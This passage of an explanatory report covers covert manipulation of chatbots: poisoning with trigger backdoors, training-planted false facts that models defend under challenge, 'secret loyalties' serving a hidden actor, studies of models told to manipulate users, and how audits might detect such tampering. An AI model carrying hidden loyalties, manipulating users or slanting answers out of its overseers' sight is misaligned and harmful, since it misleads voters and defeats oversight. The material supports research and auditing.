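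The 250-document result does not show that the same number could turn a model against rent control. When a trigger phrase appears nowhere else in the training data, the model learns about it only from the poisoned documents, much as with Germain's hot-dog championship. Rent control appears in a vast number of other documents, so 250 more would probably change little. Producing gibberish is also a very simple behaviour, whereas a slant has to hold up across thousands of different questions. And a tenant won't type a secret phrase, although a poisoner could try to use an ordinary word as the trigger.

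Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complex behaviour needs more documents. They also didn't test whether their backdoors would survive the post-training that a real chatbot goes through. When they continued training one poisoned model on clean text, the backdoor slowly weakened.

A poisoner would have to tamper with far more than 250 web pages to get 250 documents into a training set. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) estimates that only a tiny fraction of the text that someone tries to insert reaches the final training set. The paper nevertheless concludes that automated methods could tamper with enough pages. The number of pages is therefore a real obstacle for an individual but a small one for a government.

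### Making a model treat a falsehood as true

Planting a false fact is closer to shifting an answer than planting gibberish is. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, tried to plant false facts as thoroughly as they could, because the technique might also help make AI systems safer. For each false fact, they trained a 70-billion-parameter model on 40,000 invented documents mixed with an equal number of ordinary ones. They also tried writing the false fact into the system prompt.

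The model used the false fact whether it came from the prompt or from training. After training on documents in which cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F, it applied the wrong temperature when writing software for an oven. When challenged, the model often gave up a falsehood that was only in the prompt, but it usually defended one from training through a four-turn debate, even after a warning that its training had included something false. In a separate test on a reasoning model, more time to think made almost no difference.

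Training a falsehood into a model therefore takes an operator longer than adding a line to the system prompt, but it makes the falsehood much harder for users to argue with.

The training worked less well for implausible falsehoods. Those that contradicted basic knowledge, such as a different law of gravity, were brittle, and the model could often identify them when asked to find errors in a text. The most plausible ones, such as an invented decision by a golfer, looked the same as real knowledge even in the model's internal activity. Slocum and colleagues studied isolated facts, and say larger systems of belief and value judgements may be different. They also had full control over the training, unlike someone publishing on the web.

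Other work suggests that the balance of the training text matters, but that its effect is not smooth or predictable. *Layer of Truth* (2025) reports that when researchers trained models further on false statements, the models' answers flipped abruptly, and answers about some facts changed much sooner than others under the same exposure. In medicine, *Diagnosing our datasets* (2025) finds that models seem more likely to repeat a debunked claim when a larger share of the training documents support it. That is a correlation, and the general-purpose models still rejected the debunked claims in 85% of their answers to direct questions. Someone with access to a model's weights can also change its answers without using training documents. *A Scoping Review of Natural Language Processing in Addressing Medically Inaccurate Information* (2025) cites an experiment in which altering 1.1% of a model's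 weights introduced false biomedical facts.

*Misinformation Without Triggers* (Tian and Rizoiu, 2026) used real propaganda-like material, so its experiment is the closest to what a campaign would want. In January 2020, Facebook posts claimed that police in New South Wales had arrested more than 180 people for arson during Australia's bushfires. Police had taken legal action against 183 people, but only 24 of them faced charges over deliberately lit fires. The researchers trained a model on the posts and asked it for summaries, opinions and public briefings about the fires.

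In 15 of 36 answers, the model said there had been arson arrests, compared with 3 of 36 after training on corrected versions of the posts and 1 of 36 after training on neutral text. Most of the questions never mentioned arson. Only seven of the 15 answers gave the figure 183, and others said 13 or 133, so a search for 183 would have missed more than half of them. In a further test, passages with the correct figure of 24 but the words "arrests for arson" produced the false story almost as often as passages with the inflated figure. The wording of training text can therefore slant a model's answers even when every number in it is correct.

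The posts made up 1.76% of the text in this extra training, a far larger share than any campaign could expect to have of a model's whole training data. Tian and Rizoiu therefore show what a model does with a slanted story it has learned, but not how easily an outsider could get a commercial model to learn one.

They also tested whether the errors could be repaired. Further training on unrelated clean text did not remove the false capital cities the models had learned. Training on the true capitals did, and the models then preferred the right city at least 96% of the time. But in a game that used their answers to pick a city from eight cards, the corrected models chose correctly only 10.8% of the time, slightly worse than guessing. Models that had never learned the false capitals scored 88.4% after the same training. The damage was much smaller when the false statements had appeared alongside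 the true ones instead of replacing them. This part of the work also used only a small model. Even so, a developer who fixes a false answer and then asks the same question again may wrongly conclude that the problem is gone.

### Secret loyalties

A false fact slants answers on one subject, but a person who controls training might want a model that favours them on any subject where it matters. In the 2026 paper mentioned earlier, Kwon and colleagues say that a model has a secret loyalty when someone has intentionally caused it to advance a particular actor's interests and the people who use, run or inspect it don't know. The actor could be a government, a company or an executive.

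They describe such loyalties by when the behaviour is active and how wide a range of actions it covers. Suppose a large landlord has arranged for a chatbot to serve its interests.

| | The model does one fixed thing | The model judges for itself what would help |
|---|---|---|
| **Active only on a narrow trigger** | Asked about one ballot measure on rent control, it gives the same false cost estimate | Asked about that measure, it picks whichever argument seems most likely to put off this voter |
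| **Active in every conversation** | Whenever housing comes up, it recommends the landlord's flats | It looks for any chance to help the landlord, whatever the subject, and decides how |

The gibberish backdoor has a trigger and a fixed action, but it isn't a secret loyalty because it serves nobody's interests. Grok 4's searches for Musk's posts favoured his views, but by xAI's account nobody intended this.

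Researchers have built loyalties with narrow triggers and limited actions in small open models. They don't yet know whether current methods could produce the kind in the bottom right of the table, which would be the hardest to describe in advance and therefore the hardest to test for. That kind could also affect more than answers, because companies and governments increasingly let models write software and carry out tasks. For this reason, some researchers connect secret loyalties with the risk of an AI-enabled seizure of power.

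None of the poisoning experiments suggests that a stranger could create such a loyalty by publishing web pages. The people who choose the examples for post-training are best placed to do it, and some of them may not work for the developer. Souly and colleagues point out that developers often get these examples from outside contractors, whom an attacker could infiltrate, and that nobody has studied closely how practical that would be.

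## Do shifted answers change what people think and do?

Someone who secretly slants a chatbot's answers gains nothing if people ignore them. Since 2023, researchers have run experiments on how much slanted AI answers change what people think and do. The most relevant are those in which people wanted information or help with a task and didn't know about the slant. Much larger studies instructed a model to persuade people, but their results are easy to misapply, because someone who asks a chatbot which candidate supports rent control isn't expecting an argument.

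### Asking for help and getting a slant

Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) recruited 299 Americans, about half Republicans and half Democrats, for *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*. Each person used a chatbot with a liberal slant, a conservative slant or no slant, without knowing that slants were involved. All three chatbots ran on GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model. The researchers produced the slants by adding hidden text to each message, much as an operator might add a line to a system prompt.

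In one task, people used the chatbot to learn about obscure political subjects, such as covenant marriage, a form of marriage that is harder to end. About 80% of them began by asking what the subject was. Democrats who used the conservative chatbot became more supportive of the conservative ideas than Democrats who used the neutral one, and Republicans who used the liberal chatbot became less supportive of them. But on subjects that liberals usually support, the liberal chatbot moved people no further than the neutral one, apparently because the neutral one also moved them in that direction.

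In the other task, people played a mayor with leftover money to divide among public safety, education, veterans and welfare. They proposed a split, discussed it with the chatbot and then submitted a final version. Democrats who used the conservative chatbot cut education by an average of 5.7 percentage points and gave veterans 5.5 points more. Republicans who used the liberal one took 6.6 points from public safety and gave education 5.0 more. These are big changes for conversations in which people sent about five messages. But the city was imaginary, so the participants lost nothing by changing their minds, and 48% of them had asked the chatbot for its opinion.

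The slanted chatbots used much the same persuasive techniques as the neutral one. However, the conservative chatbot emphasized citizens' safety and veterans' sacrifices, while the liberal one emphasized equity and vulnerable residents.

Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026), in *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*, tested how emphasis affects opinions when the facts are accurate. They had 1,912 Americans read summaries of the Seattle general strike of 1919 and the 1968 student protests that led to ethnic studies departments. Some read Wikipedia's summaries, and others read default, liberal or conservative versions written by OpenAI's GPT-4o. Everyone then answered questions on related issues, such as whether strikes are appropriate, and the researchers scored the answers from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal).

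| Summary | Average score |
|---|---|
| Conservative GPT-4o version | 3.36 |
| Wikipedia | 3.47 |
| Default GPT-4o version | 3.57 |
| Liberal GPT-4o version | 3.67 |

The liberal version moved readers by about 0.2 points compared with Wikipedia, or 0.28 of a standard deviation (a measure of how widely people's answers vary), which researchers usually call a small effect. It moved liberals, moderates and conservatives alike, while the conservative version had a clear effect only on conservatives.

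The default version doesn't count as a shifted answer, because nobody asked GPT-4o to slant it. Its effect was half as large, and it was not detectable among liberals, moderates or conservatives separately. In Yale University's *AI's hidden bias* (2026), Daniel Karell, the study's senior author, calls the effects modest but says they could compound for people who often use chatbots for facts. That is plausible, but the study can't confirm it because participants read the summaries only once.

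Slanted writing tools may have a larger effect. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues asked 1,506 people to write a post on whether social media is good for society. Some had an assistant whose suggestions favoured one side, and in a survey afterwards their opinions had moved towards that side.

Some of the same researchers, led by Sterling Williams-Ceci of Cornell University, published two more experiments in Science Advances in 2026. Dolan (2026), in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*, describes how 1,485 people wrote a short essay on standardised testing in schools. As they typed, some saw suggestions of about 24 words that all favoured testing. Their opinions ended up nearly half a point closer to that view on a five-point scale than those of people who wrote without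 help. The shift appeared even among the roughly 30% who accepted none of the suggestions. People who read the same arguments as a list before writing shifted less.

The other experiment involved 1,097 people whose opinions the researchers had recorded weeks earlier. Participants wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for people with felony convictions, genetically modified organisms or fracking. The opinions of those who used the slanted tool shifted in the direction of its suggestions, while the opinions of those without it did not change. Most people who saw the slanted suggestions called the tool reasonable and balanced, and denied that it had influenced them.

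The researchers can't say why this happens. People may adjust their opinions to match what they have written, they may infer their opinions from it, or the tool's arguments may be the ones that come to mind when the survey starts. In any of these cases, a tenant who asks a chatbot to draft a letter to the council about rent control may be easier to influence than one who asks it to explain the policy.

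The experiment in *AI-Supported Information Seeking* (2026) comes closest to testing a shifted answer about an election. Participants used an AI search tool to learn about ranked-choice voting, in which voters list candidates in order of preference. The researchers randomly varied whether the results favoured or opposed this voting system and whether the tool's tone was neutral or flattering. The slant of the results strongly affected people's attitudes, and flattery had a smaller effect. People who already knew something about ranked-choice voting were harder to sway. Those who tended to see machines as more objective than people were easier to sway, but those who had trusted AI more beforehand were, surprisingly, less affected by the slant.

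If prior knowledge generally protects people from shifted answers, those answers will have the most effect on subjects that people know little about, such as an obscure ballot measure. These subjects are often also data voids.

### Models with orders to persuade

The largest study of AI persuasion is *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), later published in Science. It used 19 models to argue about 707 political issues in three experiments with 76,977 participants. Training a model specifically to persuade made it up to 51% more persuasive, and better instructions made it up to 27% more persuasive. Tailoring arguments to the individual and using a larger model mattered less. A tenfold increase in a model's computing power added about 1.6 percentage points to its effect, according to *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and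 Nai, 2025).

A dishonest operator wouldn't need the most powerful model or a file on each user to influence people, because it already controls its model's training and instructions.

The models persuaded people mainly by giving them a lot of information. Hackenburg and colleagues checked 466,769 of the models' claims and found that the methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. David Rand, one of the researchers, said in Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* that lies are not more compelling than the truth. A model that has to keep making factual claims seems to make more false ones.

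In a Nature study published the same week, Hause Lin and colleagues had voters talk to chatbots that supported a particular candidate. Bailey and Torres (2025), in *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion*, report that more than 2,000 Americans took part before the 2024 presidential election. After about six minutes with a chatbot that supported Kamala Harris, likely Trump voters moved 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale. Voters in Canada and Poland also shifted their views. Petrova (2025), in *AI can change political opinions*, notes that chatbots often have more effect than television advertisements.

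The participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025), so it is hard to predict the effect of a hidden slant from the 3.9 points. A hidden slant could work better, because people may resist persuasion they expect. But the effect could also be smaller in practice, because these conversations were only about the candidates, and few real users would spend six minutes discussing them with a chatbot that keeps arguing.

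Google DeepMind tested Gemini 3 Pro with a hidden goal in nine studies of 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026, *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*). Participants thought they were learning about a public policy, an investment or a food supplement. For some, the researchers told the model to push one option and use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or guilt. For others, they gave it the same goal but told it not to deceive anyone. A comparison group read cards slanted the same way, so the results measure what a conversation adds to slanted reading and probably understate the full effect of a slant.

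| Subject | Did the chatbots change opinions more than the cards? | Did they change actions more? |
|---|---|---|
| Public policy | Yes | People were more willing to sign a petition, but not to donate |
| Investment | Yes | People were more willing to stake a bonus on their choice, but not to see an adviser |
| Food supplements | In part: the manipulative chatbot changed more people's minds, but the other one was worse than the cards at strengthening existing preferences | No |

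Opinions moved more reliably than actions. Results for participants in India differed significantly from those for participants in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons. On public policy, the model used a manipulative tactic in 30.3% of its replies when told to and in 8.8% otherwise, but it was about equally effective in both cases. A company could therefore influence people without using tactics that a monitor would recognise as manipulation.

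The petitions and charities in DeepMind's studies were invented, although participants didn't know that. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) used real British petitions. The researchers told the models to get people to sign without revealing this aim, and compared the results with conversations about neutral subjects such as recycling. They concluded that AI can persuade people to act as well as to change their opinions. But signing a petition at the end of an online chat takes a few seconds, whereas people may have to remember the chat weeks later for it to affect their vote.

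### Why some warnings worked and others failed

Williams-Ceci and colleagues warned some participants beforehand that the writing tool was biased, and told others immediately afterwards. Neither made any difference to how far participants' views shifted. Three other studies from 2026 found that warnings can help, at least in conversations.

Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, ran two experiments, one of them on housing policy, in which 3,208 Americans discussed political questions with a model that was trying to change their minds. Some people first read a short notice saying that language models can be "prompted" to persuade or manipulate, and may emphasise one side of an issue. People without the notice moved 8.4 points on average on a 100-point scale, and the notice cut this movement by 48%. Telling people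 which side the model would take didn't reduce it any further. The notice didn't significantly reduce people's trust in AI generally, which suggests it made them warier of persuasion without putting them off the technology.

Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, tested labels that flag manipulation as it happens. In their experiment, 488 people asked for everyday advice from a chatbot with a harmful hidden goal, such as steering someone who asked about money towards risky decisions. From the third reply onwards, about half of them saw labels naming the kind of pressure in each message, and could click for an explanation. People without labels moved 15.3 points towards the harmful belief on a 100-point scale, while people with labels moved 3.3 points, 78% less.

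In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) tested whether ChatGPT is less persuasive when people are first told it is politically biased. Each of their 2,144 American participants held a view that most economists reject, for example that rent control improves the supply and quality of affordable housing. ChatGPT, instructed to stay truthful, tried to change their minds. People who had first read that it was biased against their own party, with details about the politics of OpenAI's chief executive, changed their views 28% less than people who had read nothing. A general notice that AI systems may still be biased despite their designers' efforts had no detectable effect.

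This last result helps explain the conflict. The general notice described bias as a defect, while the notices that worked suggested that the model might be on someone's side. Williams-Ceci's participants learned that the tool was biased, but perhaps not that anyone wanted to change their minds. Orchinik and Rand's notice worked without naming a direction, so people apparently need a reason to think the model might be steering them, even if they don't know which way.

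The task probably mattered even more. In all three studies where warnings worked, people could reply to the model's arguments. DiGiuseppe and Robison found that people who had read the strongest warning wrote more and argued more. Smith and colleagues found that people who mostly went along with the chatbot shifted further than those who objected, although this is only a correlation. People using a writing tool have nobody to argue with, because the tool presents the slant as a possible ending to their own sentence.

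A warning can work even if it comes before the biased text. Orchinik and Rand's notice appeared before the conversation and halved the effect. Williams-Ceci has suggested that people may need a warning at the moment they see the biased text, which would fit the success of the live labels. But Williams-Ceci's experiment divided 1,097 people among several groups, and may have been too small to detect a partial benefit. Putting Orchinik and Rand's notice on a writing tool could settle whether timing matters.

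A tenant who asks a chatbot about a ballot measure is somewhere between these two situations, able to answer back but with no reason to, since the reply doesn't look like an argument. Fisher and colleagues have the best evidence on whether noticing bias reduces its effect. In their study, 54% of participants given a slanted chatbot correctly said it was biased, and their views shifted about as much as the others' did. The researchers caution that their sample may have been too small to detect a difference, and that they couldn't randomly assign people to notice the bias. A warning would therefore probably reduce the effect of shifted answers by less than half.

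Live labelling also faces practical obstacles. The labels were accurate because the chatbot recorded which tactic it was about to use before writing each reply, and an operator hiding a slant would not share such a record. When Smith and colleagues tried to identify tactics from the text alone, two researchers agreed with each other only moderately, and an AI classifier hardly agreed with them at all.

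A general notice is easy to provide and doesn't need the operator's help, since a school or a newspaper could publish it. But people in the experiments read it shortly before the conversation, and its effect might fade if they saw it every day. The small print under many chatbots, which tells users that the system can make mistakes, is closer to the notice that had no effect.

Warnings can also make people less likely to accept accurate answers. In DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment, ChatGPT was correcting views that most economists consider mistaken. Without a warning, 34.4% of people completely gave up the mistaken view, compared with 22.1% of those who read the strongest warning. So anyone who wants the public to ignore an accurate chatbot can partly succeed by calling it partisan.

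### Reasons to expect smaller effects in real life

The best evidence against alarm comes from *Do chatbots inform or misinform voters?*, a paper by the UK government's AI Security Institute. The institute surveyed 2,499 adults around the 2024 general election and found that 32% of chatbot users, or about 13% of eligible voters, had used chatbots for information relevant to their vote.

It then had 2,858 people research political issues, including immigration and vaccines, with either a chatbot or a search engine. Before and after, participants said how much they agreed with a set of true and false claims. Both groups came to believe more of the true claims and fewer of the false ones, by almost the same amount, even when the researchers had told the chatbot to be more persuasive.

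The trials are strong evidence against the idea that ordinary chatbots leave voters widely misinformed. They are weaker evidence about shifted answers, because the researchers measured knowledge, and accurate information can still steer people. Shu and colleagues moved readers' opinions with accurate summaries. If a chatbot taught a tenant three true facts about rent control, all unfavourable to it, the tenant would score better on a knowledge test even if the selection had changed their opinion.

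Most experiments also measure people's opinions minutes after the slant, when its effect is probably greatest. Neither Fisher's team nor Williams-Ceci's measured whether the changes lasted. Bailey and Torres describe the effects in the 2025 persuasion studies as durable, but those studies used conversations meant to change someone's mind, and a single slanted answer may be easier to forget. During a campaign, the tenant will also hear the other side from advertisements, neighbours and perhaps a different chatbot, but may never hear it on a little-known ballot measure or a question about sunscreen.

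People in experiments also have to pay attention, whereas at home they can skim the first line of an answer and close the window. Fisher and colleagues required at least three messages to the chatbot per task, and Smith and colleagues required seven.

Even a lasting change of opinion may not change a vote. Someone who moves from 20 to 24 on a 100-point scale of support for Harris still votes for Trump. Only people who start just short of the middle change sides. Suppose that 10% of voters are spread evenly between 40 and 60, and that everyone moves four points, about as far as the likely Trump voters in the Nature study. The voters who started between 46 and 50, 2% of the total, would cross the middle. A more polarised electorate would have fewer such voters.

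### How small changes add up

The number of people who would choose differently because of a shifted answer is the number who ask, times the share of them who get the shifted answer, times the share of those readers whose choices it changes. Suppose that 10 million people ask a chatbot about an election and 20% of them get a shifted answer. If it changes the choices of 2% of those 2 million people, 40,000 would choose differently. These inputs are illustrative, and the 2% comes from the calculation above.

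| Change to the inputs | People who choose differently |
|---|---|
| None | 40,000 |
| 20 million people ask | 80,000 |
| Everyone who asks gets the shifted answer | 200,000 |
| The answer changes 4% of choices | 80,000 |
| The answer changes 0.1% of choices | 2,000 |

The numbers are multiplied together, so doubling any of them doubles the result, and the important difference between them is how uncertain each one is. Surveys can estimate how many people ask, at least to within a factor of five. The share who get the shifted answer can also be estimated, though it differs enormously between, say, a shift made through a system prompt and one made through a web page.

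The result depends most on the change in choices, because no experiment on hidden slants has measured votes. The true figure could be close to zero for a presidential race, where most people have already decided, and well above 2% for a county office that voters know nothing about.

In the starting example, 0.4% of the people who ask choose differently. If 8% of voters ask, about 0.03% of all voters switch. Each switch takes a vote from one candidate and gives it to the other, so the margin moves by about 0.06 percentage points, which would decide only an extremely close race. But if half of all voters relied on one chatbot and its operator changed the answer for everyone, the same 2% switching rate would move the margin by two points.

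## Would anyone notice?

An operator could move an election by two points, as in the last example, only if the changed answer stayed in place until people voted. If someone caught the change in the first week, the company would face pressure to undo it, and voters would hear about it. Most of the known 2025 changes to Grok were clumsy enough for outsiders to spot, but a more careful one would probably be found only if someone looked for it.

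Anyone can begin to check for manipulation. A tenants' group that suspected a chatbot of slanting its answers against rent control could ask it the same question a few hundred times in March and again in September, then compare the answers. It could also ask rival chatbots, because a change in only one of them is less likely to reflect the news, and ask in both English and Spanish. If the chatbot cites web pages, the group could try to find out who publishes them, as NPR did with the Kalamazoo Beacon.

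Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2025), in *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election*, asked 12 models more than 12,000 questions almost every day from July to November 2024. Some models' answers changed abruptly and stayed changed. GPT-4o's changed on 2 October, when OpenAI switched to a newer version of the model. Several Claude and GPT models changed on 3 September, and the researchers couldn't work out why. The news couldn't have been the cause, because these models had no access to the web. The differences were mild. For example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet used to reply that it wasn't possible to predict the vote by gender, and after the change it tended to apologise first.

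A much cheaper method shows only that something has changed. A language model gives every possible next word a probability, and some companies let software developers see these probabilities. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, sent the single letter "x" to 189 model services every hour for more than four months and tracked the probabilities for the first word of the reply. In their trials, this method could detect a single step of extra training, and at GPT-4.1's prices it would cost about 14 cents a year per model. They found 37 suspected changes. They asked some of the providers about them, but two did not reply and two said they couldn't share details. The method might not distinguish new hardware from a new political slant, and it works only on services that reveal the probabilities.

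### How audits of political slant work

Most audits of political slant don't track changes. They measure which way a model leans at one moment.

In mid-2026, Kevin Schaul of The Washington Post, one of the reporters behind the voter-guide test, put political questions written by researchers to six models. The models answered in about 30 words, without personalisation, and a reporter scored the answers, according to Mediaite's *Washington Post Investigation Finds AI Chatbots Have Huge Liberal Bias*. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* reports that 80% of GPT-5.5's answers contained only left-leaning arguments, as did 70% of DeepSeek V4 Pro's, 43% of Claude Opus 4.8's and 40% of Grok 4.3's. Even Arya, which the right-wing platform Gab says it built on "conservative principles", gave only left-leaning arguments half the time. Gemini 3.1 Pro presented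 both sides in 93% of its answers.

Audits in countries with many parties have found patterns that a left–right score would not show. In February and March 2026, a team led by Stephanie Brandl had models from several companies answer Danish candidate tests, the questionnaires voters use to compare their views with politicians'. The University of Copenhagen's *Researchers: Chatbots are biased* (2026) reports that all the models came out at or left of the centre. The team then created fictional voters from real candidates' answers and asked the chatbots which party each should choose. The chatbots disproportionately often recommended the Red–Green Alliance on the left, the Moderates in the centre and Liberal Alliance on the right. Some models never put the Conservatives, Venstre or the Denmark Democrats first.

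The Dutch data protection authority had found something similar before the Netherlands' 2025 election. According to Digital Watch's *Dutch watchdog warns AI chatbots threaten election integrity*, the chatbots suggested either Geert Wilders' far-right Freedom Party or the left-wing GroenLinks-PvdA in more than half of the authority's tests, and rarely mentioned other parties even when a voter's answers closely matched them.

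### Neutral compared with what?

These audits measure how far a chatbot's answers are from a standard the auditor has to choose. The Post counted an answer as balanced if it gave both sides. When asked whether the United States should conquer new territory by force, only Gemini offered an argument in favour, which improved its score, though many people would not call that neutral. The Decoder objects that on some topics the right-leaning position conflicts with scientific consensus or human rights. An auditor could instead compare the answers with public opinion. GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek argued against the death penalty, which most Americans have supported for decades, so they would look slanted on that subject too. But public opinion would be a poor standard for a question about vaccines.

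The Danish design comes closer to having a right answer, because a voter who answers as a Venstre candidate did could reasonably expect to hear about Venstre. But parties' positions overlap, and people also choose parties for reasons that no questionnaire covers.

In *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026) at the Center for AI Safety, a US nonprofit, tried to avoid the problem by testing for consistency. They gave models matched requests about opposing subjects, such as Obama and Reagan, or gun control and gun rights. Another model then scored whether the tone and helpfulness stayed the same across each pair. In one pair, GPT-5.5 wrote a long critique of Christianity but declined to make a "blanket attack" on Islam, offering to criticise particular doctrines and movements instead. Someone who saw only one of these replies might find it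 reasonable.

| Model | Answers with only left-leaning arguments (the Post) | Consistency between the two sides (Phan and colleagues; higher is more even) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 80% | 57.2% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 70% | 56.0% |
| Grok 4.3 | 40% | 48.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7% | 56.6% |

GPT-5.5 and Gemini were at opposite ends of the Post's test but scored almost the same on consistency. Both results could be right, because a model that always mentions both sides in a short answer can still write a harsher essay about one religion than another. Consistency isn't a neutral standard either, because somebody had to decide that the two subjects in each pair are counterparts. GPT-5.5 was also the judge that produced these scores, though Phan and colleagues report that other judges ranked the models in the same order.

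A stricter standard doesn't help to find tampering, because an altered answer won't stand out if most answers fail anyway. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that 90% of chatbots' answers about elections failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources in a May 2026 study by the company Forum AI.

An audit can find a clear slant that matches the owner's views, but it can't show whether the cause was an order, a quirk of training or a coincidence. In the Post's test, Grok took an exclusively right-leaning position on trans rights, which matches Elon Musk's. The Decoder thinks this suggests that someone intervened, and it may well be right. But in July 2025 Grok 4 was looking up Musk's posts even though, according to xAI, nobody had told it to.

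Comparing a chatbot's answers with its earlier ones can reveal a change without settling which answers are neutral. A rise from 50% to 60% in the share of answers against rent control would be one example. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* used a version of this method, giving seven chatbots political quizzes, and found that only Grok had changed noticeably as politics in Washington shifted. Gemini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 repeatedly refused to answer, so the quizzes could reveal little about them.

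### How many answers it takes

Suppose that in March, half of a chatbot's answers about rent control contain only arguments against it, and the tenants' group wants to know in September whether that share has risen. Answers vary by chance, so a small rise may mean nothing. The number of answers the group needs from each version is roughly

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × p(1 − p) / d²

where p is the starting share and d is the smallest change the group wants to be able to detect, both as fractions of 1. The 1.96 sets the test at the 5% level, meaning that if nothing has changed, it will wrongly report a change one time in 20. The 0.84 gives it 80% power, so if the share really has changed by d, the test will detect this four times in five.

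For a rise from 50% to 55%, p is 0.5 and d is 0.05, so the formula gives 2 × 7.84 × 0.25 / 0.0025, or about 1,570 answers. Because the formula divides by the square of d, detecting a change one-fifth as large takes 25 times as many.

| Change to detect | Answers needed from each version | Time to collect them from a chat app |
|---|---|---|
| 50% to 70% | About 100 | 2 hours |
| 50% to 60% | About 390 | 8 hours |
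| 50% to 55% | About 1,570 | 31 hours |
| 50% to 52% | About 9,800 | 8 days |
| 50% to 51% | About 39,200 | 33 days |

The times are based on a rate of 150 questions every three hours. Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) set themselves this limit in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* when they questioned chat apps automatically, to avoid triggering the companies' defences. If collecting a sample takes 33 days, the company may well update the model in that time, and the sample would then mix answers from two versions.

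The Post's percentages are consistent with about 30 questions per model. With samples that small, a test can reliably detect only gaps of around 30 points or more. The gap between GPT-5.5 and Gemini is easily large enough, but the three-point gap between Claude and Grok could be due to chance.

The formula also assumes that the answers are independent. Asking 30 questions 50 times each gives 1,500 answers, but they show only how the chatbot handles those 30 questions, so a change in its answers to other questions would go unnoticed.

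### Knowing where to look

A change to one subject is hard to detect in a general audit. Suppose the group spreads its questions evenly over 100 political subjects, and the operator has changed only the answers on rent control, so that all of them now argue against it instead of half. Across all the subjects, the share of answers that argue against the policy in question rises from 50% to 50.5%. Detecting that would take about 157,000 answers from each version. If the group had asked only about rent control, 20 from each would have been plenty.

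It could test each subject separately. At the 5% level, 100 tests would produce about five false alarms even if nothing had changed, so it would need a stricter threshold. Even then, about 40 answers per subject, or 4,000 in all, would be enough to detect a change this large. Collecting that many is quite feasible, but the change would be detected only if rent control were one of the subjects tested.

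But the operator could also limit the change to one congressional district, one language or one kind of voter. Testing 100 subjects in 435 districts, in two languages, for Democrats, Republicans and independents makes 261,000 combinations. At 40 answers each, collecting the more than 10 million answers from a chat app would take over 20 years at the pace above. A tester therefore has to guess what somebody might want to change. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026), which is about hidden behaviour in models that anyone can download, likewise describes testing for known behaviours as relatively straightforward and gaining assurance against unknown ones as the harder problem.

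Testers often need local knowledge to guess what to look for. The European civil liberties group Liberties tested ChatGPT and Gemini on Hungarian politics and found that they consistently under-represented Tisza, the main opposition party going into the 2026 election. Half the time, they directed users whose views matched Tisza's to the Democratic Coalition, a small party with no significant chance of entering parliament. Someone who didn't know the parties' relative size might not have noticed anything odd. Tech Policy Press' *Chatbot voting advice could help and harm voters. Let's regulate accordingly* notes that chatbots' accuracy on political facts varies by language, so testers also have to ask in the right one.

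A change aimed at one type of user is even harder to detect, because chatbots already give different users different answers. Cen and colleagues added phrases such as "I am a Democrat" or "I am Hispanic" to their questions, and every model's answers changed to some degree, Gemini's the most. If a tester finds that Democrats get different answers about rent control, that alone doesn't show that someone manipulated the model.

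Blandfort, Karayil and colleagues (2026), in *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs*, measured how far a hint from the user can move a model. They gave models choices between two options, such as which of two groups of people to save, then added a short cue in favour of one option, in most cases a single sentence. The cue moved the models' choices by 12 to 18 percentage points on average, while repeating the test without a cue moved them by only 1 to 2.5. In two of the three sets of questions, about 40% of the cases that looked neutral without a cue moved more easily in one direction than the other. None of the questions was about party politics, but most political audits give no hint of who is asking, so a model could look balanced in one and still be swayed more easily by a landlord than by a tenant.

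### The tester's chatbot and everyone else's

Many auditors question models through the developer interface (API) because it is faster and cheaper than typing into a chat app. The Post and the Copenhagen team both tested the models behind the chatbots. But the public uses the apps, which add their own system prompt, memory and search. The apps may also decline questions that the API version answers, as happened in Convovo's test.

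Wang and colleagues sent identical questions to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini through the API and the app within seconds of each other, with personalisation turned off. The API versions scored 3.4 percentage points higher for accuracy on average. Giving the API versions publicly circulated copies of the apps' system prompts and varying the other available settings did not reliably close the gap. The tests covered general ability, social bias and flattery more than politics. Still, the gap between interfaces is nearly as large as the five-point shift that the tenants' group needs 1,570 answers to detect. An audit through the API could also miss a change that exists only in the app, such as a line in its system prompt.

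Testing the app itself is also difficult. Cen and colleagues left chat apps out of their 2024 study because the apps limit the number of questions and past chats could affect later answers. They would have needed new accounts every day. Accounts with no history avoid the effect of past chats but don't resemble the ones most people have. In *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations* (2025), 800 real users of ChatGPT and Gemini asked their own chatbots the same questions, and the answers differed between users and from the bare model's answers. So there may be no single answer about rent control for an auditor to check.

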